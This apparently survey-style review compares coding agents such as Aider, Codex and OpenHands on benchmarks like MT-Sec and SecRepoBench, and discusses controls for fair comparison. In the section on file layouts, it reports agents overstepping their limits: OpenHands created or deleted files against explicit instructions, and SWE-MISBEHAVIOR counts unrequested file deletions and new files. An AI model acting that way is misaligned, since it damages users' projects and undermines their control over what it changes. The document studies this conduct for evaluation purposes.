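# Comparing coding agents on equal terms: files, prompts, approvals and reasoning budgets

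## What a coding agent is made of and what a comparison can hold fixed

A coding agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it work on software. The model reads and produces text but cannot open a file or run a test on its own. The program, called the scaffold here and often called a harness, gives the model its instructions, shows it code, carries out the actions it requests and applies the rules for stopping. Aider, Codex and OpenHands are well-known scaffolds.

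People usually compare coding agents by giving each one the same programming tasks and counting how many it solves. That count depends on both the model and the scaffold. To attribute a difference to either one, an evaluator has to keep other things the same, such as the starting files, the prompt or the amount of reasoning the model may do. The effect of each control depends on how the agent works.

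### One turn, step by step

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, followed a single request through Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Codex does not send the model that sentence alone. It first builds a list that contains:

- base instructions written for the particular model
- definitions of the tools the model may call, such as a shell for running commands
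- a note on which folders the model may write to and when it must ask permission
- any standing instructions from the user or the project
- the current folder and the type of shell
- the request itself

This list is the context, meaning everything the model can see when it picks its next step.

The model then returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". In Bolin's example, the first call prints the README. Codex runs the command, appends the call and its output to the list, and sends the whole list, which now includes the README's contents, back to the model. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times. It ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, such as "I added a diagram". The real output is the changed files, which are already on disk by then.

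The list grows with every step, and a model can take in only a limited number of tokens (word fragments) at once. When the list passes a set threshold, Codex compacts the conversation by replacing the list with a shorter one, so late in a long run the model is working from a condensed version of what happened.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put the same point formally. Let s be the state of the run at some step. The model receives only c(s), where c is the scaffold's rule for turning the state into context, and picks an action based on that. Two scaffolds with different rules c will give the same model different context at the same point in the same task. The model also has no memory between steps beyond what the scaffold resends.

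### Aider, Codex and OpenHands

These three are useful to compare because Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, ran the same model, GPT-5, in all of them. Aider is an open-source command-line program by Paul Gauthier, now in maintenance mode. OpenHands is an open-source platform that can run its agents inside containers, which are sealed-off environments on the host machine. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of all three and eight other systems, mostly in their July 2026 versions. Four differences matter for a fair comparison.

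**How files enter the context.** In Codex and OpenHands, the model finds files itself by running search commands, opening what seems relevant and using what it reads to decide where to look next. In Aider, the user names the files, on the command line or during the chat, and Aider adds their contents to the context. Aider also adds a repository map, a ranked outline of the rest of the code that takes up about 1,000 tokens by default. The ranking uses PageRank, the algorithm Google built for web pages, with extra weight for files in the chat and names mentioned in the conversation. Aider's *Usage* guide says that users can add no files and Aider will try to work out which ones need editing, but that they get the best results by choosing the files themselves.

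**How edits happen.** Aider parses and applies changes that the model writes as text in its reply. The model has no tools to call. Aider has 13 edit formats and picks one according to the model. Codex has its own patch format. The main editing tool in OpenHands replaces one exact string with another and returns an error if the old string is missing from the file or occurs there twice.

**Who approves actions.** Under the defaults in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can read files, edit them and run commands within the project folder without asking anyone. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or to use the network. A user can turn the approval prompts off or send them to a second agent that reviews each request. OpenHands has a confirmation policy that can require approval for every action, for none, or only for risky ones. In one of its risk checks, the model rates how risky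 each action is. Aider relies on a person at the keyboard. It shows the changes and commits them to Git so that the user can undo them.

**Coding agents differ in what determines when the work is finished.** Codex stops when the model replies without a tool call. OpenHands runs until the conversation reaches a "finished" state, and it also checks for five patterns that suggest the run is stuck, such as repeating the same action. Aider treats each reply as a complete attempt. It applies the edits, checks the code for errors, and sends any problems back to the model, up to three times by default. The user then decides whether to ask for more.

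An automated benchmark has no user. This matters little for Codex and OpenHands once someone has decided how to handle approvals, but Aider needs a script to act as the user. What the script does, including which files it adds and whether it requests a second attempt, affects Aider's score.

### How widely scaffolds vary

Scaffolds often differ as much as these three do. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds, each at one exact version, along 12 dimensions. The number of tools the model can call ranges from 0 in Aider to 37 in Moatless Tools, a research scaffold, though a typical Moatless session exposes about 15.

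Scaffolds differ somewhat less than their tool counts suggest. Every scaffold that lets the model choose its next step gives it some way to read, search, edit and run code. The minimal mini-swe-agent does all of this through a single tool, the shell.

Compaction is a more serious difference, since it determines what the model still has in view after fifty steps. Rombaut found seven approaches:

- mini-swe-agent does nothing, and crashes when the context overflows.
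- SWE-agent keeps the first result and the most recent ones and drops what lies between.
- Prometheus gives each stage of the work its own message list, so no single list grows very long.
- Moatless Tools fills a token budget with the newest material first.
- Aider, Codex and OpenHands have a model write a summary once the history passes a threshold.
- Gemini CLI does the same, then runs an extra step to check whether the summary lost anything important.
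- Cline lets the model itself call for a summary.

Scaffolds differ just as much in how they control a run. Agentless is a fixed sequence of scripts with no agent loop, while Moatless Tools can search a tree of alternative solutions and return to earlier branches. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds combine several kinds of loop. Rombaut suggests experiments that would hold the model constant and vary either the loop with the tools fixed, or the compaction method with the loop fixed. These would isolate which part of a scaffold matters, but they are hard to run on finished products because most of them mix the logic of a single step with the logic of the whole run. Moatless Tools is an exception, since switching from a plain loop to tree search is a configuration choice.

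The survey is limited because one person classified the agents, with help from language models whose findings he checked against the source, and he ran no benchmarks. Its details also go out of date quickly. Barbaste and colleagues found that by July 2026 a rewrite of OpenHands had cut its compaction methods from ten to three. They also found that Codex now refreshes its model-specific instructions from a server while it runs, whereas Bolin had described them in January as bundled into the program. So the name "OpenHands" doesn't identify a specific design without a version number, and for Codex even a version number may not identify the instructions it ran with.

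### Three questions about one score

Three benchmarks are common in these comparisons. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent 500 real issues from open-source projects on GitHub, all of which human reviewers judged solvable. An issue counts as resolved if the project's tests pass on the agent's code. SWE-Bench Pro has harder tasks that span several files, and it is designed to exclude material that models had already seen in training. Terminal-Bench gives an agent jobs to do through a command line, such as building a program or configuring a server, and then tests the result.

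Zhang and colleagues write a benchmark score as B(M, H), the score of model M in scaffold H. The notation is simple, but it makes clear that there are three different things someone might want to know:

- **The model question:** which model is better? This compares B(M, H) for two models in the same scaffold.
- **The scaffold question:** which scaffold is better for a given model? This compares two scaffolds with the same model inside.
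- **The product question:** which complete agent is better? Here both the model and the scaffold may differ.

Suppose an evaluator runs model P in scaffold X and model Q in scaffold Y. The first agent resolves 60% of the tasks and the second 66%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The evaluator does not run the other two pairings. Here are three ways those might have come out:

| Pairing | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
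|---|---|---|---|
| P in X (run) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Q in Y (run) | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Q in X (not run) | 54 | 68 | 50 |
| P in Y (not run) | 72 | 58 | 55 |

In case 1, P is the better model by 6 points in either scaffold, and Q's agent scores higher only because scaffold Y adds 12 points over X. In case 2, Q is the better model by 8 points and Y is slightly worse than X. In case 3, neither model is better overall, since P wins by 10 points in X and Q wins by 11 in Y. The evaluator's two numbers fit all three cases equally well. They are enough to answer the product question, because Q in Y beats P in X in every case, but not to determine which model or scaffold is better.

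A little algebra shows why. The 6-point gap is the sum of two parts:

B(Q, Y) − B(P, X) = [B(Q, X) − B(P, X)] + [B(Q, Y) − B(Q, X)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the model while keeping scaffold X. The second is the effect of then changing the scaffold while keeping model Q. The brackets equal −6 and +12 in case 1, +8 and −2 in case 2, and −10 and +16 in case 3. Both contain B(Q, X), which nobody measured.

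In case 3, the measured effect of the model also depends on the order of the changes. It is −10 points if the evaluator changes the model first and +11 if the evaluator changes the scaffold first. The 21-point difference is the model–scaffold interaction, the part of the result that depends on which model is paired with which scaffold. It is zero in cases 1 and 2. Zhang and colleagues argue that a ranking of models describes the models themselves only if this interaction is small, and they doubt that it is. The evidence on its size in practice conflicts.

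Published scores often have the same gap. Barbaste and colleagues included a table of SWE-bench Verified results in the spring 2026 edition of their study, with OpenHands at 77.6%, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) at 72.7% and Codex at 69.1%. They removed these figures from the comparison in the July edition, partly because the systems' developers had obtained them with different model generations and configurations. The figures are therefore not good evidence that OpenHands is a better scaffold than Codex.

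M can stand for several models. In the version Rombaut examined, Codex used one model to write code, another to judge the risk of actions, and two more to maintain its memory of past sessions. Aider can use a cheaper "weak model" for summaries and commit messages. Selecting the same main model in both agents therefore does not guarantee that their other models match. H has to include the scaffold's version and settings as well as its name. Because the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, B(M, H) is best read as an average over many runs, though a published score may come from only one.

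### Equal inputs and equal opportunity

Comparing agents "on equal terms" can mean giving them equal inputs or equal opportunity. With equal inputs, every agent gets the same files, prompt, approval rule, reasoning effort and limits. With equal opportunity, each agent gets the set-up in which it does its best, which is often its native configuration, the settings its makers ship or recommend. The two can conflict, because identical settings may keep some agents from doing their best.

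When a bug could be anywhere in a project of several hundred files, an evaluator can choose among three starting conditions, none of them neutral. Starting every agent with no files named is normal for Codex and OpenHands, but it puts Aider in the mode its developers describe as second best. Naming the right files only for Aider tells it where to look for the bug, which the other two must still work out. Naming them for every agent makes the inputs equal, but it removes most of the searching from the test, and searching is a large part of what Codex and OpenHands are for.

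Prompts raise the same difficulty. Codex has different instructions for different model generations, so replacing them with one standard text makes the inputs equal but removes instructions OpenAI had fitted to the model. Zhang and colleagues accept running every model in one standard scaffold as a valid design, but they likewise point out that any such scaffold contains choices that suit some models better than others.

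Equal opportunity also has problems, and they are harder to see in a results table. An evaluator who has used OpenHands for a year will probably find better settings for it than for Aider, and there is no obvious point to stop searching for better ones. If the evaluator tunes the settings on the benchmark's own tasks, the score partly measures how well they were tuned to those tasks. If two agents differ in five settings, nobody can trace a gap between their scores to any one of them.

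Which kind of equality to prefer depends on the question. Someone choosing a product will run it roughly as its makers intended, so equal opportunity is the natural standard, perhaps with a common cap on cost. Comparing scaffolds requires the same model at the same reasoning effort, but each scaffold can keep its own prompts and tools, because they are part of what is being compared. Isolating one component, such as the edit format, is the only aim that requires everything else to be identical. Comparing models requires a single scaffold with the same settings for both, and the answer then holds for that scaffold. In case 3 above, an evaluator using scaffold X would have reported that P was the better model, and one using Y would have reported Q.

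## Aider, Codex and OpenHands on one model: the MT-Sec comparison

Rawal and colleagues' benchmark, MT-Sec, tests whether a model or agent can write code that is both correct and secure when the user's request arrives over several messages. They ran GPT-5 alone and then inside Aider, Codex and OpenHands, keeping the inputs equal, to examine the scaffold's effect for one model under one set of controls.

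### How MT-Sec sets and grades a task

MT-Sec starts from 792 tasks in two older benchmarks. SecCodePLT supplies tasks that fit in a single file, and BaxBench supplies backends, the server side of web applications. Each task has functional tests, which check that the code does its job, and security tests, which check for a known type of weakness, such as letting an attacker run system commands. A language model rewrote every task as three conversations of three turns each, giving 2,376 multi-turn tasks in six programming languages. Automated checks caught omissions such as a missing function name, and human experts reviewed the conversations.

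The conversations follow three patterns:

- **Expansion** builds up from a foundation. In one example the user asks for a function that logs chat messages, then for separate chat rooms, and finally for a version that rejects messages over set limits.
- **Editing** has the user change direction. One user twice asks for code that signs messages with a fixed hashing algorithm, then wants to choose the algorithm, with an error for any insecure choice.
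- **Refactoring** asks for the whole function at the start, followed by two requests to reorganise it, for example by splitting it into smaller functions.

The original tests run once, on the code after the third turn. A task and its three multi-turn versions therefore have the same tests, though nothing checks the code from the first two turns. The final code can be correct and secure, be correct but insecure, or fail the functional tests. The correct-and-secure rate is the share of tasks whose final code is both correct and secure.

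Conversations make the tasks harder even for a model with no scaffold. In the chat example, OpenAI's o3 model capped the number of messages but left out a check for very large ones, which it had included when it received the whole request at once. Most of the difficulty seems to come from carrying requirements through code that keeps changing, rather than from the length of the conversation. Rawal and colleagues tested the effect of length by replacing the first two turns with requests from unrelated tasks. On the SecCodePLT tasks, o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 56.8% in a single turn, 58% after two unrelated turns and 38.7% on expansion. When they put all three expansion turns into one long message, it scored 51.8%.

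### GPT-5 alone and in three scaffolds

Every scaffold ran the same version of GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, with the same starting files, temperature zero where the model allowed it, and a script that approved all actions and supplied the user's turns. In this table, the first number in each cell is the correct-and-secure rate and the number in parentheses is the share of tasks with correct but insecure code, both in percent:

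| | GPT-5 alone | Codex | Aider | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single turn | 51.4 (10.9) | 50.1 (15.1) | 53.0 (14.8) | 52.5 (18.0) |
| Expansion | 34.9 (11.9) | 29.0 (15.9) | 25.7 (14.8) | 27.2 (17.5) |
| Editing | 40.0 (14.1) | 35.6 (14.4) | 38.8 (13.8) | 35.1 (16.1) |
| Refactoring | 44.3 (10.5) | 43.9 (14.8) | 43.0 (10.4) | 40.3 (14.0) |
| Multi-turn average | 39.7 (12.2) | 36.2 (15.0) | 35.8 (13.0) | 34.2 (15.9) |

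The three scaffolds have similar scores. The best and worst differ by 2.9 points in single turn (about 23 of 792 tasks) and by 2.0 points on the multi-turn average. Gaps this small could be due to chance. The order also changes from one measure to another. Codex comes last in single turn but first among the scaffolds on the multi-turn average, while Aider leads them on editing but trails on expansion.

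The comparison with GPT-5 alone is more consistent. The model scores higher without a scaffold than in any of the three scaffolds on all three kinds of conversation. These nine comparisons share only three baseline scores, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent ones, but the gaps on expansion are fairly large, at 5.9 to 9.2 points. Even GPT-5 Mini alone averages 39.2% on the multi-turn tasks, more than the full GPT-5 averages in any scaffold. The project's leaderboard obscures this because it ranks entries by single-turn score. It puts GPT-5 in Aider first, although eleven entries below it have higher multi-turn averages.

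Adding the two numbers in a cell gives the share of tasks where the code worked, secure or not. In the single-turn setting, that share is 62.3% for GPT-5 alone, 65.2% in Codex, 67.8% in Aider and 70.5% in OpenHands. Every scaffold helped GPT-5 write working code. OpenHands helped most, but 7.1 points of its 8.2-point gain came from insecure code, which functional tests alone would not have revealed.

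Over several turns, the gain in working code disappears. GPT-5 alone produces working code 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.2% in Codex, 50.1% in OpenHands and 48.8% in Aider. Codex nearly matches the bare model on working code, and its correct-and-secure rate is lower almost entirely because more of that code is insecure. Aider's correct-and-secure rate is lower mostly because more of its code doesn't work. Rawal and colleagues attribute the agents' multi-turn losses to failures that build up from turn to turn, such as confusing files and making errors in tool calls.

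The paper's headline drop of 20–27% from single-turn to multi-turn is larger than the table's averages suggest. It is consistent with the percentage-point drop on expansion, the hardest of the three patterns. Averaged over all three, the drop is 11.7 points for GPT-5 alone and 13.9 to 18.3 points in the scaffolds. In a NeurIPS 2025 workshop version, Rawal and colleagues reported a drop of 15–20% across 30 models and likewise found that scaffolding improved correctness but sometimes reduced security.

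### Aider with sixteen model settings

GPT-5 is the only model tested in all three scaffolds, but Rawal and colleagues also tested Aider on the SecCodePLT tasks with 16 model settings, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. In single-turn tests, Aider raised the correct-and-secure rate for 15 of the 16, and the average gain across all 16 was 9.2 points. With o4-mini, the rate was 68.8% in Aider and 56.8% without it.

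The effect reverses on expansion tasks. The same o4-mini scored 33.0% in Aider and 38.7% alone, and Aider lowered the rate for at least 14 of the 16 settings. The largest drop was for Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, from 41.9% alone to 7.0%, largely because it could not produce edits in the format Aider had picked for it. But most other models lost 2 to 8 points, much like GPT-5, so the reversal is probably a real property of Aider on these tasks under these controls.

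The single-turn gain is less certain for GPT-5. Aider added 12 points to o4-mini's score but only 1.6 to GPT-5's. The o4-mini figure covers only the single-file tasks, while the GPT-5 figure covers the whole benchmark, including the BaxBench backends. These results don't show whether the newer model had less to gain or Aider helps less with backends.

### Tasks where a scaffold has more to work with

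MT-Sec's tasks are self-contained, with no large project to search, and the agents did not receive the tests. They could therefore make little use of two of the main things a scaffold offers a model. When Rawal and colleagues gave Aider the benchmark's own unit tests and let it retry after a failure, o3's correct-and-secure rate on expansion rose from 37.8% to 78.1% after one retry and to 92.7% after up to three. Those tests are also used for grading, so the result is closer to a ceiling than to a realistic score. Still, a developer's project often has some tests, and an agent that can run them has an advantage MT-Sec's agents lacked.

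An overlapping group at the University of Maryland has tested scaffolds on real projects. Shen, Dilgren and colleagues (2025), in *SecRepoBench*, removed a security-sensitive piece of code from each of 318 functions in 27 C and C++ projects and asked models and agents to fill it in. The projects' own unit tests check correctness, and an input known to crash the vulnerable version checks security. There is one request and no conversation. GPT-5 alone got 39.3% of the tasks correct and secure, against 50.6% in Aider and 51.3% in OpenHands. (Codex was not among the scaffolds.)

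These gains of 11 to 12 points are far larger than any GPT-5 made on MT-Sec. The obvious reason is that the agents could explore the whole project, while the model alone saw only five related functions chosen by a keyword search. Part of the gain therefore reflects the weakness of that search, and a model given better-chosen context might close some of the gap. Shen and colleagues also used medium reasoning effort, whereas MT-Sec used low.

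The security pattern from MT-Sec does carry over. OpenHands again produced the most correct code and also the most code that was correct but insecure. The correct-but-insecure share, calculated as the correct rate minus the correct-and-secure rate, was 14.8% for GPT-5 alone, 18.9% in Aider and 28.3% in OpenHands.

*SecRepoBench* also shows that the effect of switching scaffolds can depend heavily on the model. GPT-5 scored almost the same in Aider and OpenHands, so testing only GPT-5 would suggest that the choice between them hardly matters. But o3 rose from 43.4% in Aider to 53.5% in OpenHands, while GPT-4.1 fell from 39.0% to 29.3%. GPT-4.1 kept misusing OpenHands' text-replacement tool and got stuck in loops. MT-Sec's scores for its three scaffolds could likewise be close only because the model was GPT-5.

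*SecureVibeBench* (2025) tested Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent with five models, including GPT-5, on tasks that recreate situations where developers introduced real vulnerabilities. All the agents did poorly. SWE-agent had the best average, producing correct and secure code on 14.3% of tasks, and OpenHands was close behind.

### Newer models and versions

The MT-Sec results come from OpenHands 0.57.0, codex-cli 0.39.0 and Aider 0.82.1, all running an August 2025 version of GPT-5. The project's leaderboard listed nothing newer as of February 2026. All three scaffolds and the leading models have changed a good deal since, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's agents.

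A later study, *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026), ran the same three scaffolds and Claude Code on one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The task was to write tests from a description of what software should do. Aider and OpenHands ran with the model's reasoning turned off, Claude Code ran with it on, and Codex ran both ways. On one measure, Codex scored 57.6 with reasoning off and 82.8 with it on, so only its reasoning-off runs are a fair comparison with Aider and OpenHands. The task also differs too much from MT-Sec's for the study to confirm or overturn MT-Sec's findings.

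Two other benchmarks include Codex and OpenHands but not Aider. In *CODA-BENCH* (2026), agents must find the relevant data in a large, messy collection before analysing it. GPT-5.5 completed 60.3% of the tasks in Codex, 59.7% in OpenHands and 61.1% in the minimal mini-swe-agent, an even narrower spread than on MT-Sec. *SaaSBench* (2026) reports substantial differences between scaffolds when GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each run in OpenHands, Codex and Claude Code on long projects to build business software. The commercial scaffolds often did better than the open-source OpenHands. The paper attributes this to their closer tracking of files, commands and errors, and to small advantages adding up over a long project. This is plausible, but comparing whole scaffolds doesn't test it.

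### The missing native-configuration runs

MT-Sec ran each scaffold only under the controls. It did not also run them in their native configurations, so it can't show how the controls affected the scores.

The study did not measure how much its controls raised or lowered each agent's score. Under those controls, Codex's multi-turn average was 36.2 and Aider's was 35.8. If the controls lowered Aider's average by even half a point more than Codex's, Aider would lead in native configuration. If they lowered Codex's more, its native lead would be wider than 0.4 points.

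The starting files probably did not affect all three agents equally. Rawal and colleagues created them because Aider had trouble constructing files itself. They note that Codex and OpenHands handle this better, but gave them the same files for fairness. This made up for Aider's weakness and restricted the other two. OpenHands also needed a special prompt to continue to the third turn, because it tended to end the conversation after one or two.

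The same gap affects the comparison with GPT-5 alone. The bare model wrote its code as text and had no project folder to manage. The agents had to work inside the files they were given, and on the BaxBench tasks they had explicit instructions not to create, move or rename files. Their multi-turn averages are 3.5 to 5.5 points below the bare model's. The difference may come from using a scaffold at all, or from using one under these restrictions, which a developer would not normally impose.

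The closest thing to a native run is a small test of Aider's repository map. The map is on by default, but it was off in the main experiments because the tasks needed no context from other files. Turning it back on for four models changed their expansion scores by −3.1 to +0.3 points. This suggests that turning it off did Aider little harm, though the test didn't include GPT-5.

Filling the gap would take three more sets of runs, one per scaffold, with the same model, tasks and tests but each scaffold's own settings. The difference between an agent's two scores would be the combined effect of all the controls on that agent. To find out which control was responsible, an evaluator would then have to remove the controls one at a time.

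## Starting every agent from the same files

A benchmark's test script may import a function from a specific file or start a server with a fixed command, so a correct program saved under the wrong name can fail. Evaluators can avoid this by creating the files before the agent starts. This also prevents differences in how well scaffolds set up projects from affecting a comparison meant to measure code writing.

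In MT-Sec, Rawal and colleagues supplied minimal files to make up for Aider's weakness. Each SecCodePLT task began with one empty file. For BaxBench tasks, a function used the benchmark's metadata to create nearly empty folders and files, with brief notes on what each was for.

On the BaxBench tasks, Rawal and colleagues put the rule against creating, moving or renaming files in a paragraph at the end of every user message. They told the agent to "stick strictly to the existing file structure". The agent could leave a file untouched if it seemed redundant, since a later turn might need it. They wanted to stop agents drifting away from the layout and to cut very long runs.

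Most of MT-Sec's 792 starting tasks need only one file, so they have no real file structure to supply. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) combines 28 applications with 14 web frameworks to get 392 tasks. Only four of the frameworks (Django, Rails, Nest and Lumen) spread a project over several files, which makes 112 multi-file tasks. The other 280 BaxBench tasks and all 400 SecCodePLT tasks need a single file, and together they make up 86% of MT-Sec's starting tasks.

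### One task with and without the layout

One BaxBench task is to write a calculator server in Django, a Python framework. A client sends an expression such as 3 + 4 − 2, and the server returns 5. The grader starts the server with a fixed command and sends it ordinary requests. It then attacks the server, for example with an expression that would run code on it.

Suppose Codex gets this task with an empty folder. BaxBench's prompt for Django names the files the project needs, but Codex has to create them. It could run Django's project generator from the shell or write each file by hand. It would then write the calculator, connect it to a web address in another file, adjust the settings and start the server to check that everything works. If it put the settings in the wrong folder, the server wouldn't start and every test would fail, even if the calculator code were correct.

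Because the layout supplies the files under the right names, the test no longer covers project setup or file placement. It still weakly tests whether an agent can find the right file, since the agent has to choose from a short list, except on single-file tasks, where there is only one option.

This helps Aider most, because its script now has files to add to the chat. Codex and OpenHands lose an advantage, because they are good at running a setup command, reading the error and fixing the problem. The rule also forbids some good engineering, such as putting the code that checks expressions for safety in its own file, which many developers would prefer. For Lumen, a PHP framework, BaxBench's standard prompt explicitly allows new files, so an agent that received both texts had contradictory instructions.

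No published study appears to have run the same scaffolds with and without a predefined layout. If removing the layout changed one agent's results on a tenth of the 112 multi-file tasks, all in the same direction, its score would move by 1.4 points, which could be enough to reorder scaffolds with scores this close. Those tasks would be the natural ones to use for testing the layout's effect on Codex and OpenHands, but Aider's trouble with creating files could affect its results on single-file tasks too.

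### When agents break the rule or get stuck on it

Rawal and colleagues found that OpenHands did not always follow instructions. It sometimes created or deleted source files, or added tests, configuration folders and README files, while files that needed code stayed empty. Codex sometimes failed to find files that were in its folder, and because it couldn't add or rename any, it could get stuck and spend tokens on reasoning that made no progress.

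Rawal and colleagues don't report how often either happened. BaxBench's functional tests reach the server only through web requests, so an extra README does no harm, but an agent that writes its code in a new file and leaves the supplied one empty will probably fail.

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, did count such actions, on tasks drawn from 115 GitHub projects. Their agents included OpenHands and Claude Code but not Aider or Codex. The table shows how often OpenHands created or deleted files that nobody had asked it to, as a percentage of runs:

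| Type of task | Created, GPT-5 | Created, Qwen3-Coder-30B | Deleted, GPT-5 | Deleted, Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.3 | 10.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Moving or deleting files | 1.5 | 6.5 | 16.5 | 8.5 |
| Running or testing code | 21.0 | 78.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Writing code is the task closest to MT-Sec, and GPT-5 almost never left extra files behind when doing it. MT-Sec used the same model, which is some reason to think the problem was uncommon there too. But Do and colleagues asked for one function in a finished project, whereas MT-Sec's agents built a program over three turns from almost nothing. The high deletion rates in the middle row also partly reflect wrong guesses, since some of those tasks ask the agent to work out which file doesn't belong and delete it.

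Written rules seem to be a weak way to stop agents from creating or deleting files unasked. When Do and colleagues added rules about staying within the task to OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash, unrequested deletions fell from 7.0% to 4.5% of runs, but unrequested new files rose slightly, from 6.4% to 7.2%. A system that gave the agent a few narrow editing tools chosen for each task, and matching rules, cut unrequested new files to 2.2%. The agent could still get around those tools through OpenHands' ordinary editor and the shell.

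An evaluator who needs a fixed file layout would do better to enforce it with file permissions. An easier option is to compare the list of files before and after each run and report violations separately from failed tests.

### Naming the right files in an existing project

When the task is to fix a bug in an existing project, the file layout already exists, but the evaluator can still tell the agent which files to change. Several studies have tested such hints, and the effect depends heavily on what else the hint contains.

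Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a test across scaffolds in *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?*. Their benchmark, Phoenix-bench, has 511 real issues from projects written in Verilog and SystemVerilog, languages for describing circuits. They gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands a list of the files that the developers' own fix had changed. Claude Code's resolve rate rose from 38.6% to 39.9%, and the other two gained almost exactly the same amount, so the agents' ranking did not change.

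With the list, Claude Code solved 120 tasks it had previously failed but failed 113 of the 197 it had previously solved, a net gain of seven. Zou and colleagues attribute the losses to the list, which they think led the agent to edit files that were fine and ignore related files that weren't listed. This is plausible, but some results would have changed on any second run. Repeating the run without the list would show how many.

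There are two other reasons for caution. Each agent ran on a different model. Hardware bugs also often spread across many connected modules, so knowing which file contains a bug may help less than in ordinary software.

Phoenix-bench also suggests that Aider has more to gain from such a list, although Zou and colleagues didn't give it one. With GPT-5.2 in both scaffolds, Aider edited 34.6% of the files in the developers' fixes and OpenHands edited 50.7%. The gap was at least 15 percentage points on all four models they tried.

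More detailed hints have a larger effect. In *SHERLOC*, Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) found that agents on SWE-bench Verified spent 48% of their turns looking for the fault before writing a first fix. They had a separate model search for the fault and give the agents its suspected location, its likely cause and a possible solution. Across five models in SWE-agent and OpenHands, these hints raised the resolve rate by 4.4 points on average and cut total tokens by 23%.

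The hints helped SWE-agent more than OpenHands. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, SWE-agent rose from 44.7% to 54.0%, while OpenHands rose from 49.4% to 53.0%. OpenHands led by 4.7 points when both agents had to search, but trailed by 1.0 when both had the hints. An evaluator who provided the hints to make the comparison fairer would have removed most of the evidence that OpenHands was the better scaffold for that model.

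A plain list of files would probably have had a smaller effect. When Tamoyan and colleagues removed one part of the hint at a time, leaving out the solution idea reduced performance the most. In a test with a larger Qwen model in OpenHands, hints raised the resolve rate from 74.8% to 80.4% on tasks where a judge rated the hint highly, but lowered it from 38.5% to 31.3% on the other tasks.

An agent may not have to search for the files even when they are withheld. In a control experiment, a model with no access to the project and no file paths in the issue text still identified about 58% of the files that needed changing. SWE-bench uses popular projects, and models have seen a lot of their code in training.

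Two agents can also receive the same file in different forms. Aider puts the whole file in the context, while Codex and OpenHands can read just part of it. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) compared whole files with shortened versions on the 71 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose fixes change at least two files. The model got the correct files and one attempt. It solved at least as many tasks with the shortened versions, using at most about a third of the tokens. So the form probably affects token use more than the resolve rate, at least when the model can't go back and read more.

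### Repository maps and indexes

A scaffold can also supply information about files the agent hasn't opened, as Aider's repository map does. When Rawal and colleagues switched the map back on for four models, the correct-and-secure rate on the SecCodePLT tasks changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Model in Aider | Single turn | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | −1.7 | −2.2 | −2.8 | +0.3 |
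| o3 | +1.3 | −3.1 | +3.5 | +0.9 |
| GPT-4o | +3.2 | +0.3 | −1.7 | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −4.0 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −2.0 |

Seven of the 16 results went up and nine went down, with an average change of −0.4 points. That looks like noise, and it isn't evidence about how useful the map is in a large project.

In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate aid on real projects. SuperCoder, a scaffold from their company SuperAGI, has an index that lets the model search code by meaning or by exact words and see which functions call which. They ran SuperCoder with the index, SuperCoder without it, and OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that relies on ordinary text search. All three used Claude Opus 4.7 on 91 tasks in Go, Java and Python, with three runs each.

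| | SuperCoder with index | SuperCoder without index | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve rate | 50.4% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| Reached a relevant file among its first five | 84.5% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Average turns | 28.3 | 36.2 | 36.0 |
| Cost per solved task | $2.30 | $2.84 | $2.92 |

On the Python tasks, the index raised the rate at which SuperCoder reached a relevant file early from 42.4% to 82.9%, but the resolve rate rose only from 45.5% to 47.6%. As on Phoenix-bench, the agent often failed for reasons other than not finding the right file.

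The 8.5-point difference in resolve rate is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), but how much an index would add to another scaffold is less clear. Without its index, SuperCoder was far worse at finding files than OpenCode, which never had one. This suggests that SuperCoder's design depends on the index, so removing it leaves an agent that is unusually bad at searching. With its index, SuperCoder led OpenCode in resolve rate by a smaller margin, which could be due to chance (p = 0.087).

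Switching features off to make scaffolds equal generally causes this problem. The scaffold built around the disabled feature loses the most, and the resulting setup may not resemble any product people use.

Bhola and colleagues also tried Aider in a pilot but dropped it. Aider rebuilds its whole prompt on every turn, including the map and the file contents, so the model's provider can't reuse work on the earlier text. They judged that this made Aider's costs too different from the other agents'.

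### Tests and old commits in the folder

Of everything an evaluator might leave in the folder, the tests seem to matter most. The jump that Rawal and colleagues saw on expansion when Aider could retry against the grading tests also appeared in the single-turn setting. These are the correct-and-secure rates there:

| Model in Aider | No tests | One retry | Up to three retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 67.2% | 94.7% | 98.9% |
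| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 63.4% | 93.8% | 99.2% |
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 78.2% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 54.2% | 92.2% | 96.0% |

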